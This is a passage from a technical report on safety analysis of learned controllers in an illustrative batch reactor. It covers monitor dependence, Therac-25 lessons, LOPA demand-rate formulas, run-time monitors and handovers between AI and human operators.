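A policy can also come to depend on protection even when the reward has no flaw of this kind. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, some of them with a run-time monitor that replaced or adjusted unsafe actions, and then tested them with the monitor on and off. Besides the pendulum, the tasks included docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. The table shows the docking results for one training algorithm and one type of monitor. Each row is an average over ten policies.

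| Docking task | Penalty when the monitor acts | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The policies in the first row depended severely on the monitor and had apparently learned to dock by letting it control their speed. In two dimensions, penalising policies for using the monitor reduced this dependence but did not remove it. In three dimensions, the penalised policies did about as well without the monitor as with it. The pendulum policies succeeded every time, with or without it. Hamilton and colleagues also found that policies trained in the same way could differ in how much they depended on the monitor purely because of the random numbers used in training, so engineers would have to test the particular policy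 they intended to install.

*Learning When to Act (2026)* presents the same effect as an advantage. Removing the monitor and its penalty made performance worse on three simulated tasks, which the paper explains by saying that the monitor provides "a hard safety floor" that the policy can use. Relying on the monitor in this way may be reasonable if it is designed to act many times an hour. But a plant's interlock is supposed to act only once in several years, and a policy that relied on it in the same way would itself create demands on the interlock.

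It is unclear how far these results apply to an interlock. The monitors corrected an action and let the task continue, so a policy could benefit from them repeatedly. An interlock trip stops production, so a policy should gain less from it if the reward includes the full cost. For the illustrative reactor, engineers could run the trained policy in the simulator with the interlock disabled. If many more batches then reached 130 °C, the policy would be relying on the interlock.

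### What happens after a trip if training left it out

Hamilton and colleagues trained their most consistently successful policies without a monitor, using only a penalty for breaking the safety limits. An engineer might therefore leave the interlock out of the simulator too. The policy would then have to learn to avoid high temperatures by itself, but it would never have seen the plant after a trip.

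Suppose the interlock in the illustrative reactor closes the feed valve 60 minutes into a batch. The policy is commanding feed but the flow reading is zero, a combination that never occurred in training. The policy might respond by commanding more feed. As the temperature falls, it might also cut the coolant too soon, while reactant remains in the tank (UCA-10). If the operator resets the interlock half an hour later, the feed returns at whatever rate the policy is then commanding (UCA-5). A policy that had learned to use elapsed time as a substitute for the amount of reactant would also misjudge the batch's progress by half an hour.

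*FAITH (2026)* gives some experimental evidence that leaving protection out of training can make a controller perform worse. It pairs a policy with a learned safety filter, another kind of run-time monitor. When the researchers trained the policy without modelling how the filter changed its actions, the policy did not adapt to the filter and earned less reward. Safety also declined slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions.

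ElMezain and colleagues tested something closer to a restart. In their semi-batch reactor, the feed pump stopped from the fifth hour to the tenth and then started again. The learned controller adjusted the remaining feed and reached the target concentration in 27.86 hours, compared with 28.7 hours when the original feed schedule continued. Its training used random starting states and random actions, which probably helped it cope with an interruption. But it relied on the concentrations in the tank, which the illustrative controller cannot measure. The simulation also held the temperature constant, so the returning feed could not have caused a runaway however much accumulated.

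Engineers could add trips to the training simulator at random times, including during batches that are going well, and continue each simulation through the reset. Random trips would expose the policy to closed valves without rewarding it for causing them. The drawback is that the simulator must then accurately model an unusual state, in which a hot, partly reacted batch is no longer receiving feed. It must also model the operator, who might reset the interlock after two minutes or two hours.

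A simpler precaution is to have the trip set the policy's feed request to zero and hold it there until an operator deliberately raises it. This prevents feed from returning suddenly after a reset. It does not control the coolant, which an operator or an automatic controller must keep adjusting while the remaining reactant is used up.

### How working interlocks hid a fault in the Therac-20

A working interlock can make it harder to notice that the controller is dangerous. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the best-known example, which involves two radiation-therapy machines, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, that shared some software.

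The Therac-20 and Therac-25 could both treat patients with X-rays or electrons. If an operator selected one and then quickly corrected it to the other, the software could miss the change and leave parts of the machine set for different beams. The Therac-20 had independent hardware circuits that prevented the beam from turning on in this condition, while the Therac-25 relied largely on software for the same protection.

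In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive 180 rads from a Therac-25. The operator, who was experienced and typed fast, corrected the setting from X-rays to electrons and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that indicated too small a dose. It often stopped for minor reasons, so she pressed the key to continue, as she normally did. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads. He died five months later. The same fault killed a second patient at the clinic that spring.

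Ever since the Therac-20 arrived at the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers had tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem would disappear for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger experimented with the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. He found that the software fault behind those accidents was also causing the trips, though on the Therac-20 it had only been a nuisance.

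A similar fault in the illustrative reactor might cause several trips with X = 0.10. Each time, the temperature stays below 130 °C, the plant loses some production, and the operator resets the interlock. The same policy could bring the tank to 110 °C with X = 0.30 when the catalyst is weak, and the harmless trips would be evidence of the problem, just as the blown fuses were. But the staff might reasonably conclude from those trips that the controller is a little aggressive and the protection works.

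Confidence in safeguards can also discourage people from investigating. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed unexplained burns after treatment on a Therac-25, the hospital considered an overdose unlikely. The manufacturer had recently modified the machine and claimed that the changes made it at least five orders of magnitude safer. The staff recognised the overdose only after a second accident there, about a year later.

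Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. A plant that keeps its interlocks could still repeat part of that mistake by copying a policy with a good record to a second reactor that has a slower valve or a higher trip limit. The policy earned its record alongside the first reactor's interlock, and the second interlock might not stop the same mistakes. A similar problem could arise if the plant replaced a hardware interlock circuit with a programmable one. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

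The comparison with the Therac fault is limited because a trip caused by a policy may depend on a build-up that no instrument recorded, and the network contains no faulty line of code to find. Borger could reproduce the Therac fault by typing the right sequence, and programmers could read the code that caused it.

Plants can still learn more from each trip by saving the controller's readings and commands and replaying the batch in a simulator with the interlock disabled. Engineers should vary the catalyst activity and stirring in the replay, since a trip that ended safely at 125 °C might have ended at 155 °C under slightly different conditions. They could also calculate the highest value of T + X·ΔT in every batch, including those without a trip, and investigate if it rises from batch to batch. Both checks depend on a simulator or heat calculation that is accurate near the limit, where the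 plant has the least data to test it.

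## How much risk reduction can still be claimed for the interlock?

Process engineers usually justify an interlock with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which is a short multiplication. An analyst estimates how often something will go wrong, then multiplies by the probability that each layer of protection fails to stop it. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the simplest form:

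accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × …

where each p is the PFD of one layer. The analyst compares the result with the accident frequency the plant can tolerate. If the result is too high, the gap gives the PFD that an extra interlock would need.

Suppose the interlock on the illustrative reactor has the same figures as the first tank's: one hidden failure in 100 years, a full test every year and a PFD of 0.005. Any two of its three sensors can trip it, so most of those failures would be in the single shut-off valve. With 0.1 demands a year from the process control system, the estimate is again 0.0005 accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years. This counts only accidents in which the valve fails to close, not those in which the interlock trips too late to help. If the owners tolerate one accident in 1,000 years, the design passes.

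Now suppose a learned controller finishes batches faster by running closer to 110 °C, and causes two demands a year. The interlock is unchanged, but the accident rate is now 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years.

### More than one demand a year

That figure is too high. The interlock fails only 0.01 times a year, so the figure would require every failure to cause an accident, but the yearly test must catch some failures before the next demand arrives. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* gives a more extreme example, with 100 demands a year on an interlock that fails once in 25 years. Multiplying gives two accidents a year, which is impossible if each accident needs a new failure of the interlock.

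A better formula starts from the failure. Let λ be the rate of hidden failures, T the time between tests and D the demand rate. If the interlock fails with time s left until the next test, and demands arrive at random, the probability of at least one demand before the test is

1 − e^(−Ds)

The failure is about equally likely to happen at any point between two tests, so the analyst averages this probability over all values of s from 0 to T:

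1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)

Multiplying by the failure rate gives the accident frequency:

λ(1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT))

This assumes that technicians repair the interlock after an accident, so each failure causes at most one accident. For λ = 0.01, T = 1 and D = 2, the result is about 0.0057 accidents per year, or one accident in 176 years.

| Demands a year | Demand rate × PFD | Formula above |
|---|---|---|
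| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00048 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0057 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |

The two methods agree when demands are rare. As demands become frequent, the formula's result levels off at λ, because a demand then almost always occurs between a hidden failure and the next test. King uses a simpler approximation from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, λ(1 − e^(−DT/2)), which gives about 0.0063 for the reactor. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* (Zimmermann and Hildebrandt, 2024) derives a single exact formula for low, medium and high demand.

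The correction lowers the estimate by less than half. The reactor still has nearly twelve times as many accidents as it did with 0.1 demands a year, far more than its owners tolerate. Accidents per demand fall from 0.0048 to 0.0028 even though the valve is the same, and an analyst could mistake this drop for a more reliable interlock.

An average of two demands a year can lead to far fewer than 0.0057 accidents a year if the demands are clustered. Suppose a bad delivery of catalyst arrives once in ten years and causes 20 demands in a month. If the valve closes on the first demand, it has little time to fail before the other 19, so the accident frequency stays near 0.0005 a year. A policy's mistakes may well cluster like this, so analysts would need to know when the demands came as well as how many there were.

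### A lower SIL for the same valve

The standards deal with frequent demands by changing the measure of reliability. According to *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025), the process-industry standard IEC 61511 classes an interlock as low-demand if it faces at most one demand a year and as high-demand otherwise. For high-demand interlocks, the standard allows either the PFD or the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, but gives no guidance on choosing between them.

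In low-demand mode, the illustrative interlock's PFD of 0.005 falls within SIL 2. In high-demand mode, its failure rate of 0.01 a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, falls within SIL 1 (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ an hour). If the plant still needs SIL 2, it may also need a second shut-off valve. Lundteigen and colleagues report that a high-demand SIL 2 interlock must tolerate one hardware fault, while a low-demand one need not tolerate any.

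King is more worried about plants that spend too much on their interlocks. In his example from the oil and gas industry, an interlock protects a drum from overpressure about 22 times a year, with two mechanical devices behind it. The low-demand calculation gives a requirement of SIL 2, while the high-demand one shows that SIL 1 is enough. The illustrative reactor has no such devices behind its interlock, so its owners can't save money this way.

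The dividing line of one demand a year is a convention. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction "somewhat arbitrary", and the table above shows no abrupt change there. Accident rates can also be hard to calculate for interlocks near the line. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a system with two channels, either of which could provide the protection. Between low and high demand, the standard PFD formula greatly overstated the accident rate, while the per-hour formula could understate it. The per-hour formula leaves out the time a failed channel can stay hidden, which might be months at two demands a year. A plant that fitted a second valve because of its learned controller would therefore need a more careful calculation than the one-valve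 formula above.

Testing the interlock more often could also bring the reactor back to one accident in 1,000 years. With two demands a year, technicians would have to test it about every 39 days. Lundteigen and colleagues warn that very frequent tests disrupt operation and wear out the equipment, and suggest also counting successful responses to real demands as tests. Eisinger and colleagues add that this works only if staff record each demand and check the individual components afterwards. If the owners kept the yearly test, the reactor would meet the same target only if the learned controller caused no more than about one demand every 4.7 years.

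### A sensor error that defeats both systems

All of these calculations assume that the cause of the demand does not affect the interlock. Jahanian points out that LOPA's multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of one another and of the initiating event.

Suppose 5% of the original 0.1 demands a year come from a sensor error that also blinds the interlock. For example, a technician might calibrate all the reactor's temperature sensors against the same faulty instrument. Those demands always end in an accident, while the interlock stops most of the others:

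0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0055

That is about eleven times the original estimate, and almost as bad as the jump to two demands a year. Making the valve ten times as reliable would only lower the figure to about 0.0050. The 5% is also hard to check, because it amounts to one event in 200 years.

Learned controllers could make such errors more likely because they often use many inputs, and the ENEOS system uses hundreds. On the illustrative reactor, engineers might copy the interlock's three temperature readings to the policy to improve its training. The interlock's wiring to its valve would be unchanged, but if all three sensors drifted low, the policy could overheat the tank while the interlock read a safe temperature. Keeping the interlock's readings out of the policy's inputs would avoid this but reduce the policy's performance somewhat.

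Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis when layers depend on each other. A fault tree starts with the accident and works down to its causes through AND and OR gates. For the reactor, the top gate would be an OR between "sensor error affecting both systems" and "other demand AND valve fails to close", which gives the same sum as above.

### The credit for a control system

The original figure of 0.1 demands a year also needs support. Process-safety engineers generally read IEC 61511 as limiting what an analyst may assume about an ordinary process control system. The assumed dangerous failure rate can be no lower than 10⁻⁵ an hour, and if the system serves as a layer of protection, it can be credited with reducing risk by no more than a factor of 10. Both limits are at the lower edge of SIL 1 in the bands that Lundteigen and colleagues reproduce, so an analyst who claimed more would be treating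 the control system as if it were an SIS.

A rate of 10⁻⁵ failures an hour is about 0.088 a year, or one failure in 11 years. So 0.1 demands a year is close to the lowest rate an analyst could use for an ordinary control system. A learned controller runs on similar computers, which can fail in the usual ways, and errors in its policy add to those failures.

Published results are far from that rate. The best imitation network that Beja-Battais and colleagues tested broke its power-distribution limit in 2.2% of 48-hour runs, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. That is 46 times the 10⁻⁵ an hour allowed for an ordinary control system. The comparison is rough, because breaking that limit is not the same as creating a demand on an interlock, but it gives no reason to assume 10⁻⁵ an hour for a learned controller without further evidence.

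The factor of 10 is easier to support for a particular upset. If the cooling water fails, a good policy might stop the feed before the temperature reaches 110 °C. Success in all of 29 simulated cooling failures would show, at 95% confidence, that the policy misses fewer than one in ten, provided the simulator is accurate. The analyst could not claim this credit for an upset that the policy itself had caused, because the policy would be both the cause of the upset and the protection layer against it.

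### Thirty years without a demand

Operating experience could support the demand rate, but it accumulates slowly. If demands arrive at random at a rate of D a year, the probability of none in t years is e^(−Dt). Setting this to 5%, as in the zero-failure calculation for test runs, gives

e^(−0.1t) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / 0.1 ≈ 30 years

The plant would need 30 years without a demand on the interlock to support a rate of 0.1 demands a year at 95% confidence. The controller at Yokkaichi first took over its valves in January 2022, so it can't yet have five years of experience. Five years without a demand would support a rate no lower than about 0.6 a year.

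A plant would discover a bad controller much sooner. At two demands a year, the chance of seeing none in two years is under 2%. Engineers could therefore start with a stronger interlock and assume a cautiously high demand rate, then reconsider as evidence comes in. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from the functional-safety consultancy exida, argues that the process industries cannot verify demand rates before operation, and that a wrong assumption can make accidents nearly ten times as frequent as is tolerable. It suggests that designers assume at least one demand in ten years, even if they predict fewer.

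Simulation is faster. If the illustrative reactor runs 300 batches a year, 0.1 demands a year is one demand in 3,000 batches, and about 9,000 simulated batches without a demand would support that rate. At ten minutes per batch, that takes about two months on one processor. The result would apply only to the simulator, though, and differences between the simulator and the plant are likely to cause many of the demands.

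### Idaho's score for individual predictions

Some researchers have tried to estimate reliability from the training data instead. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, propose a method called DARE (Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation). It compares each new input, together with the network's prediction, with nearby examples from training. The score is

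r = Q × average of e^(−2d)

where Q is the network's success rate on its training data and d is the distance to a nearby training example. Engineers scale d by how far from an example they think the network can be trusted in each variable. A prediction that matches its neighbours exactly scores Q, and one far from all of them scores close to zero.

The researchers tested DARE on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled nuclear reactor, in which one of two coolant pumps slowed down. A network used the coolant flow and the temperature above the core to predict the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which operators generally can't measure. The network was meant to guide operators and did not control anything itself. The researchers trained it on 125 simulated pump failures and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10 °C.

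The network made 510,000 predictions across 255 new pump failures similar to those in the training data, and about 80,000 were wrong. DARE, set to reject any prediction scoring below 0.5, rejected all the wrong ones and about 46,000 correct ones. In a colder set of the same size, it rejected all 121,195 wrong predictions, but also 178,829 correct ones, or 46% of all correct predictions. When the researchers tuned the settings on the training data to reject as few predictions as possible, DARE accepted about 500 wrong predictions in the first test set.

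These are good results for a filter, but the score is not a failure probability. Shorthill and colleagues say that reliability is difficult to quantify for such models. Their first formula gave erratic results and implied that software wears out with use. Their alternative, which they acknowledge may be incomplete, multiplies Q by the average closeness to the training data. If Q is 1 and the average closeness is 0.95, the estimated reliability is 0.95 per prediction. For a controller that acts every 10 seconds, that would mean about 54 failures in a three-hour feed, whether or not any action was actually wrong, so the estimate could not be used in a LOPA.

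On the illustrative reactor, DARE would probably flag a full feed into a tank at 70 °C, because no training example would be close. It would probably miss the weaker catalyst, which barely changes the readings. It might also miss slow sensor drift. The drifting sensor in the Idaho tests moved by 0.1 °C per second, so its readings moved away from the training data within minutes. A real sensor might take months to drift by 3 °C. DARE is also designed for networks without memory, and a policy that estimated unreacted reactant from past readings would need memory.

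### Unsafe control actions in a fault tree

Analysts can still work out which combinations of events cause an accident, even if they can't estimate how likely the policy is to make a mistake. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes HAZCADS (Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems), which Sandia National Laboratories developed for nuclear plants. Analysts draw a control structure and list unsafe control actions, as in STPA, and separately build an ordinary fault tree. They then insert the unsafe control actions into the tree as events whose causes they have not yet worked out. Solving the tree produces cut sets, combinations of events that together cause the loss.

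Williams and Clark tried this on an invented but realistic system that supplies water to a nuclear plant's two steam generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets, all of them hardware failures. Adding the control actions raised the total to 256. Of the new cut sets, 120 combined control actions with hardware failures, and 100 contained only control actions. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so the analysts could give them less attention. The study concerned cyberattacks and faults in conventional digital equipment, and did not include a learned controller.

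For the illustrative reactor, a stuck coolant valve and a stuck shut-off valve form an ordinary cut set. Too little coolant from the policy (UCA-7) and a stuck shut-off valve form a mixed one. The most worrying cut set involves no hardware failure. The policy feeds while unreacted reactant is high (UCA-2), and the interlock leaves the feed open because the temperature is below 110 °C (UCA-11). LOPA would miss this cut set because the interlock's PFD does not include UCA-11.

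By design, HAZCADS assigns no probabilities to its cut sets. Multiplying separate probabilities for UCA-2 and UCA-11 would be wrong anyway, because the interlock is certain to leave the feed open whenever the policy overfills a tank that stays below 110 °C.

### Assuming that the policy always fails

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2021) avoids the need for a software failure probability in a different way. It is a US nuclear industry draft on the NRC's docket, not NRC guidance, and it combines STPA with probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts first assume that a new digital safety system fails completely, and calculate how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. If the increase is more than 10⁻³ a year, the designers must change the design. Smaller increases fall into four bands,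 each requiring a different level of rigour. The team then uses STPA to find loss scenarios, chooses measures against them, and scores those measures against the level required.

The scores rate the quality of the measures and do not estimate how often the system will fail. The draft also lets a plant rely on measures other than a differently designed backup, and a similar kind of safety case worried NRC staff in Thomas's trial.

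Its opening assumption is useful for the learned controller, though. Suppose the policy on the illustrative reactor causes a demand in every one of its 300 batches a year. The formula for frequent demands then gives just under 0.01 accidents a year, because accidents of this kind cannot outnumber the interlock's own failures. To reach one accident in 1,000 years, the owners would need an interlock that failed a tenth as often, which would be SIL 2 on the per-hour scale, but they would not need to estimate the policy's reliability.

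The bound holds only if a working trip stops every accident. If one batch in 1,000 reached 110 °C with too much unreacted reactant for the trip to help, the reactor would have another 0.3 accidents a year, thirty times the bound. The smaller feed pump would reduce that number, but improving the interlock's valve would not.

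## What happens when control passes to a monitor or an operator?

When the interlock on the illustrative reactor acts, the feed stops and the plant loses production. A run-time monitor or an operator can instead keep the batch going, by changing the policy's commands or by setting the valves in its place. They might also catch a build-up of reactant at 90 °C, which the interlock cannot detect. But a monitor and an operator are controllers too, and their process models can be wrong. Hong and colleagues repeated the third and fourth steps of STPA after designing the controllers for their own system, and the reactor analysis needs to do the same to check whether the added controllers are sufficient or introduce new problems.

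### A monitor for the example reactor

A run-time monitor sits between the policy and the valves. Each time the policy proposes a command, the monitor predicts the state the command would put the plant in. If that state is in a set of safe states, the monitor passes the command; otherwise, it replaces it. Once the plant has enough safety margin again, the policy's commands go through unchanged.

For the illustrative reactor, the monitor can use S = T + X·ΔT, the temperature the tank would reach if cooling failed, where X is the unreacted fraction of the batch's reactant and ΔT = 150 °C as before. The safe set contains every state in which S is no higher than 130 °C. At T = 90 °C, X can be at most 40/150, or about 0.27.

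The reaction itself does not change S, but feed raises it and cooling lowers it. If a fraction u of the batch's reactant enters each minute, and the jacket removes enough heat to cool the contents by c °C a minute, then S rises each minute by

150u − c

This ignores the temperature of the feed. At the full rate of a three-hour feed, 150u is 150/180, or about 0.83 °C a minute. In a cool tank whose contents react slowly, the jacket might remove only 0.2 °C a minute, so S would rise by about 0.63 °C a minute.

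A crude monitor could allow full feed until S reached 130 °C and then close the valve. Hobbs and colleagues describe a smoother kind, a filtering monitor, which changes each command as little as possible. It limits how fast the system can approach the boundary, and the limit tightens as the margin shrinks. With h = 130 − S as the margin, the reactor's monitor would choose the feed rate closest to the policy's request that satisfies

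150u − c ≤ αh

where α is a number the designers choose. Suppose α is 0.1 per minute. With 10 °C of margin, S may rise by up to 1 °C a minute, so the policy can feed at the full rate. With 4 °C left, S may rise by only 0.4 °C a minute. The jacket removes 0.2, so the feed may add 0.6, and the monitor cuts it to about 72% of the full rate. At the boundary it allows 24%, which adds exactly as much as the jacket removes.

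This works only if every state in the safe set has an available command that keeps the system in that set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum safe distance from another but is closing too fast to avoid a collision. A safe set based on distance alone would wrongly include that state. The condition is easier to meet in the reactor, because zero feed always stops S from rising, provided the valve closes promptly and the jacket doesn't heat the tank.

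Hobbs and colleagues also describe switching monitors, which substitute a prepared safe action and then return control, and latched monitors, which keep control until a stated condition holds. If a switching monitor on the reactor closed the feed at S = 126 °C and reopened it just below 126 °C, the valve could open and close repeatedly. A latched monitor could keep the feed closed until S fell to 120 °C. At 0.2 °C a minute, that would take half an hour, during which the policy would receive a feed flow reading of zero. The policy's designers would have to include such pauses in training for the same reason they would include trips.

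The weak point is X, because the monitor would have to estimate it from the heat calculation considered earlier for the interlock. To allow for an error of about 6 °C late in a batch, engineers could lower the limit on S to 124 °C. The maximum amount of unreacted reactant allowed at 90 °C would then fall from 0.27 to 0.23 of the batch, and some batches would take longer. The calculation should also use different sensors from the policy, because one bad reading could otherwise cause errors in both.

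If a monitor prevented nine in ten of the two demands a year from the learned controller, 0.2 a year would remain. The formula for frequent demands would then give about 0.00094 accidents a year, down from 0.0057 and just within the owners' target of one in 1,000 years. This assumes the monitor and the interlock don't fail from a common cause. The stronger reason to fit a monitor is that it could act on UCA-2 (feeding when there is already a lot of unreacted reactant) at temperatures where the interlock does nothing.

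### New entries in the UCA table

The monitor can pass a command, replace it, or return control to the policy. Applying the four types of unsafe control action to these actions gives the illustrative entries below, which continue the numbering of the earlier table.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-22: Leaves the feed command unchanged while unreacted reactant is high [H-2] | The heat calculation overstates how much has reacted |
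| Given | UCA-23: Cuts the feed although the reactor can safely take more [H-3] | Noise in a coolant reading |
| Given | UCA-24: Adds so much coolant that the reaction slows while the feed continues [H-2] | The designers limited T but forgot X |
| Wrong time or order | UCA-25: Cuts the feed after unreacted reactant has already become high [H-1, H-2] | The calculation takes too long |
| Stopped too soon | UCA-26: Returns control while unreacted reactant is still high and the policy is requesting feed [H-2] | The rule for returning control uses only temperature |

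UCA-24 is the monitor's version of UCA-8. It is the easiest of these to overlook, because a monitor that adds coolant whenever the tank gets warm would pass any test that recorded only temperature.

### A neural network in formation flight

The STPA by Hobbs and colleagues covers the same kind of arrangement in an aircraft. In their hypothetical formation-flight test, called Have Leash, the network would fly a modified F-16 or Learjet, with a safety pilot and a test engineer on board, behind a crewed lead aircraft.

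In the control structure, the network sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to a filtering monitor. The monitor sends its output to a selector, which also receives the safety pilot's commands and passes one set or the other to the aircraft. A separate envelope monitor determines which set the selector uses. It switches the selector to the pilot's commands if the pilot asks for control or if a measurement such as airspeed or angle of attack crosses a fixed limit. This makes the envelope monitor the closest equivalent to an interlock, though it hands control to a person rather than ending the flight.

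Hobbs and colleagues went through the signals between these components and wrote requirements for each unsafe action they found. This is a selection:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Commands a manoeuvre that would bring the aircraft too close together | Training ignored the safety constraints | Train with penalties, with the monitor, or with both |
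| Filtering monitor | Provides no safe command when the aircraft needs one | Someone switched it off, then on again when the aircraft were already too close | The interface must check for this and warn the crew |
| Filtering monitor | Corrects a command too late | The calculation overran its time slot | The calculation must finish within part of the slot |
| Selector | Sends the aircraft an unsafe command | The monitor produced no output | The selector must switch to the pilot |
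| Envelope monitor | Does not switch when the pilot asks for control | An internal fault | It must default to the pilot if it has a fault |
| Safety pilot | Takes over too late | Distraction, or losing sight of the lead aircraft | The pilot should end the test if either lasts too long |
| Safety pilot | Takes over too early | Not knowing the monitors' limits | The crew must review the limits before every test |

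Only one of these rows concerns the network. Most of the others cover ordinary engineering, such as time slots, switches and briefings, and would also apply to a conventional autopilot. The network's requirement is the hardest to verify, because a policy trained with penalties can still break its limits, and one trained with the monitor can come to depend on it.

The diagram also shows that the pilot's request for control goes through the envelope monitor. A single fault in the monitor could therefore block both the automatic protection and the pilot, which is why the default to pilot control matters. Kim and Lundteigen's gas compressor had a similar weakness in the path of its shutdown command. At a chemical plant, the operator's override should bypass both the monitor's computer and the learned controller's.

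Working through the signals led Hobbs and colleagues to add several kinds of feedback to the design, including the status of the network and the selector. The display of the envelope monitor's status also needed care, because if it wrongly showed that the pilot did not have control, nobody might be flying the aircraft.

Some of the aircraft requirements would need changing for a batch reactor. If the network stops sending commands, the filtering monitor must repeat the last command it received or, if it received none, keep the aircraft flying as it is. That is sensible for an aircraft in level flight, but on the reactor, repeating the last feed command would keep adding reactant. A better default would be zero feed while an ordinary control loop holds the temperature.

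Their rule about nested limits applies more directly to the reactor. The filtering monitor has to work within the envelope monitor's limits, with enough space between the two sets of limits that noise doesn't keep ending the test. The reactor's monitor would similarly have to act well before the interlock trips at 110 °C.

The study did not test any of this. Hobbs and colleagues wrote the requirements before anyone had built the system, and they describe them as at an early research stage. They leave designers to set the acceptable rates of missed and needless corrections. They also assume daylight, good visibility, planned manoeuvres and no other aircraft nearby except one taking photographs. The safety pilot can check the instruments by looking out of the window, but nobody can look into the reactor to see how much reactant is left.

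Hobbs and colleagues say theirs was the first STPA of a neural network controller with a run-time monitor. The later cases considered here are less like a chemical plant with an interlock. Senczyszyn and colleagues studied a drone with no separate protection, and Hong and colleagues applied their method to a hiking app. The closest recent design, for hydrogen fuelling, has an independent shutdown system but uses AI only to advise operators.

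### How tightly to limit the AI

Adelard divides automatic monitors into three kinds. An environment monitor checks that the AI's inputs are within a range known to be safe. A health monitor looks for signs of uncertainty inside the AI, and a behaviour monitor checks its outputs against fixed bounds. The filter on the illustrative reactor is mainly a behaviour monitor.

Adelard has little confidence in the first two kinds of monitor for current AI. A useful environment monitor would have to recognise inputs unlike the training data, but engineers would have to build it from the same data, so it would be about as hard to justify as the AI. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detection. It also warns that a network's "confidence value" is not a probability and should not be used in a reliability calculation. An environment monitor on the reactor would probably miss a weak catalyst,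 as the Idaho score would.

Adelard describes three overlapping regions for placing the limits. In the safe region, the system is safe according to its hazard analysis. In the effective region, the system's supplier has shown through specification and testing that it works well. The operational envelope, the range of conditions expected in normal use, should lie entirely within both.

A system that leaves its operational envelope may recover without help if it is still both safe and effective. If it is no longer safe or no longer effective, the monitor should intervene, either by bringing the system to a safe state or by handing control to something else. A weak catalyst could take the illustrative reactor out of the effective region while S was still below 130 °C. An ideal monitor would intervene at that point, but one that only calculated S would let the policy continue.

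Adelard says that monitors have to limit an AI system to make it both effective and safe, but recognises that tight limits remove some of the reason for using AI. A plant that allowed the policy to operate only in conditions engineers had tested would lose much of the policy's ability to handle new ones.

At the extreme, engineers can limit the equipment so that every possible command is safe, as with the smaller feed pump. Adelard treats this as a separate approach because the system no longer has to detect wrong outputs. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also be safe behind such a limit, so the owners would still have to show that the AI was worth having.

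Adelard expects that conventional equipment will rarely be able to take over from AI, since a plant that could be run well without AI probably would be. A person would then have to take over, such as one of the operators who used to run the Yokkaichi column by hand. In the illustrative reactor, an ordinary control system could instead finish the batch by following a slow written recipe. The batch would take longer, but nobody would have to take over a half-finished reaction at short notice.

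### When the handover is the hazard

In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (2025), Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues at the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald argue that the main condition for highly automated nuclear plants is that the risk is acceptable when control passes between AI and people. Small modular reactors are a newer kind of nuclear reactor that relies more on safety measures that need no power or human action.

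Mascherona and colleagues use a scale of automation that runs from manual control at level 1 to full autonomy at level 5, which they rule out for nuclear plants. At level 3, a person and a machine share control, and the person can override the machine when a fallback trigger occurs, such as a crossed safety margin or a fault in the automation. At level 4, the machine is in control under constant supervision, and the person steps in during an emergency or when the machine prompts them to. The illustrative reactor is close to level 4.

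They apply STPA to seven general control actions that could occur at level 3, level 4 or both:

- The person watches for fallback triggers.
- The machine watches for triggers and checks itself for faults.
- The machine asks the person to take over.
- The person asks the machine to give back control.
- The person takes over from the machine.
- The person passes control to the machine.
- The machine takes over from the person.

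A handover can be unsafe because the person fails to act, for example by continuing to monitor after a trigger has appeared instead of taking over. It can also be badly timed, as when the machine requests help only after the process has entered a critical phase, or stops monitoring before the person has fully taken control. The person might also take over without knowing the state of the plant, leave the takeover incomplete, or return control while a trigger is still present.

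The causes listed for the machine include wrong or missing feedback, hardware failures, mistaken software requirements and gaps in the training data. People may trust the automation too much or too little, lack training, or be distracted. The display between the person and the machine may be obstructed or switched off. These are reasonable starting points, but "gaps in the training data" needs the same further work as "improper design and training" did for the insulin pump.

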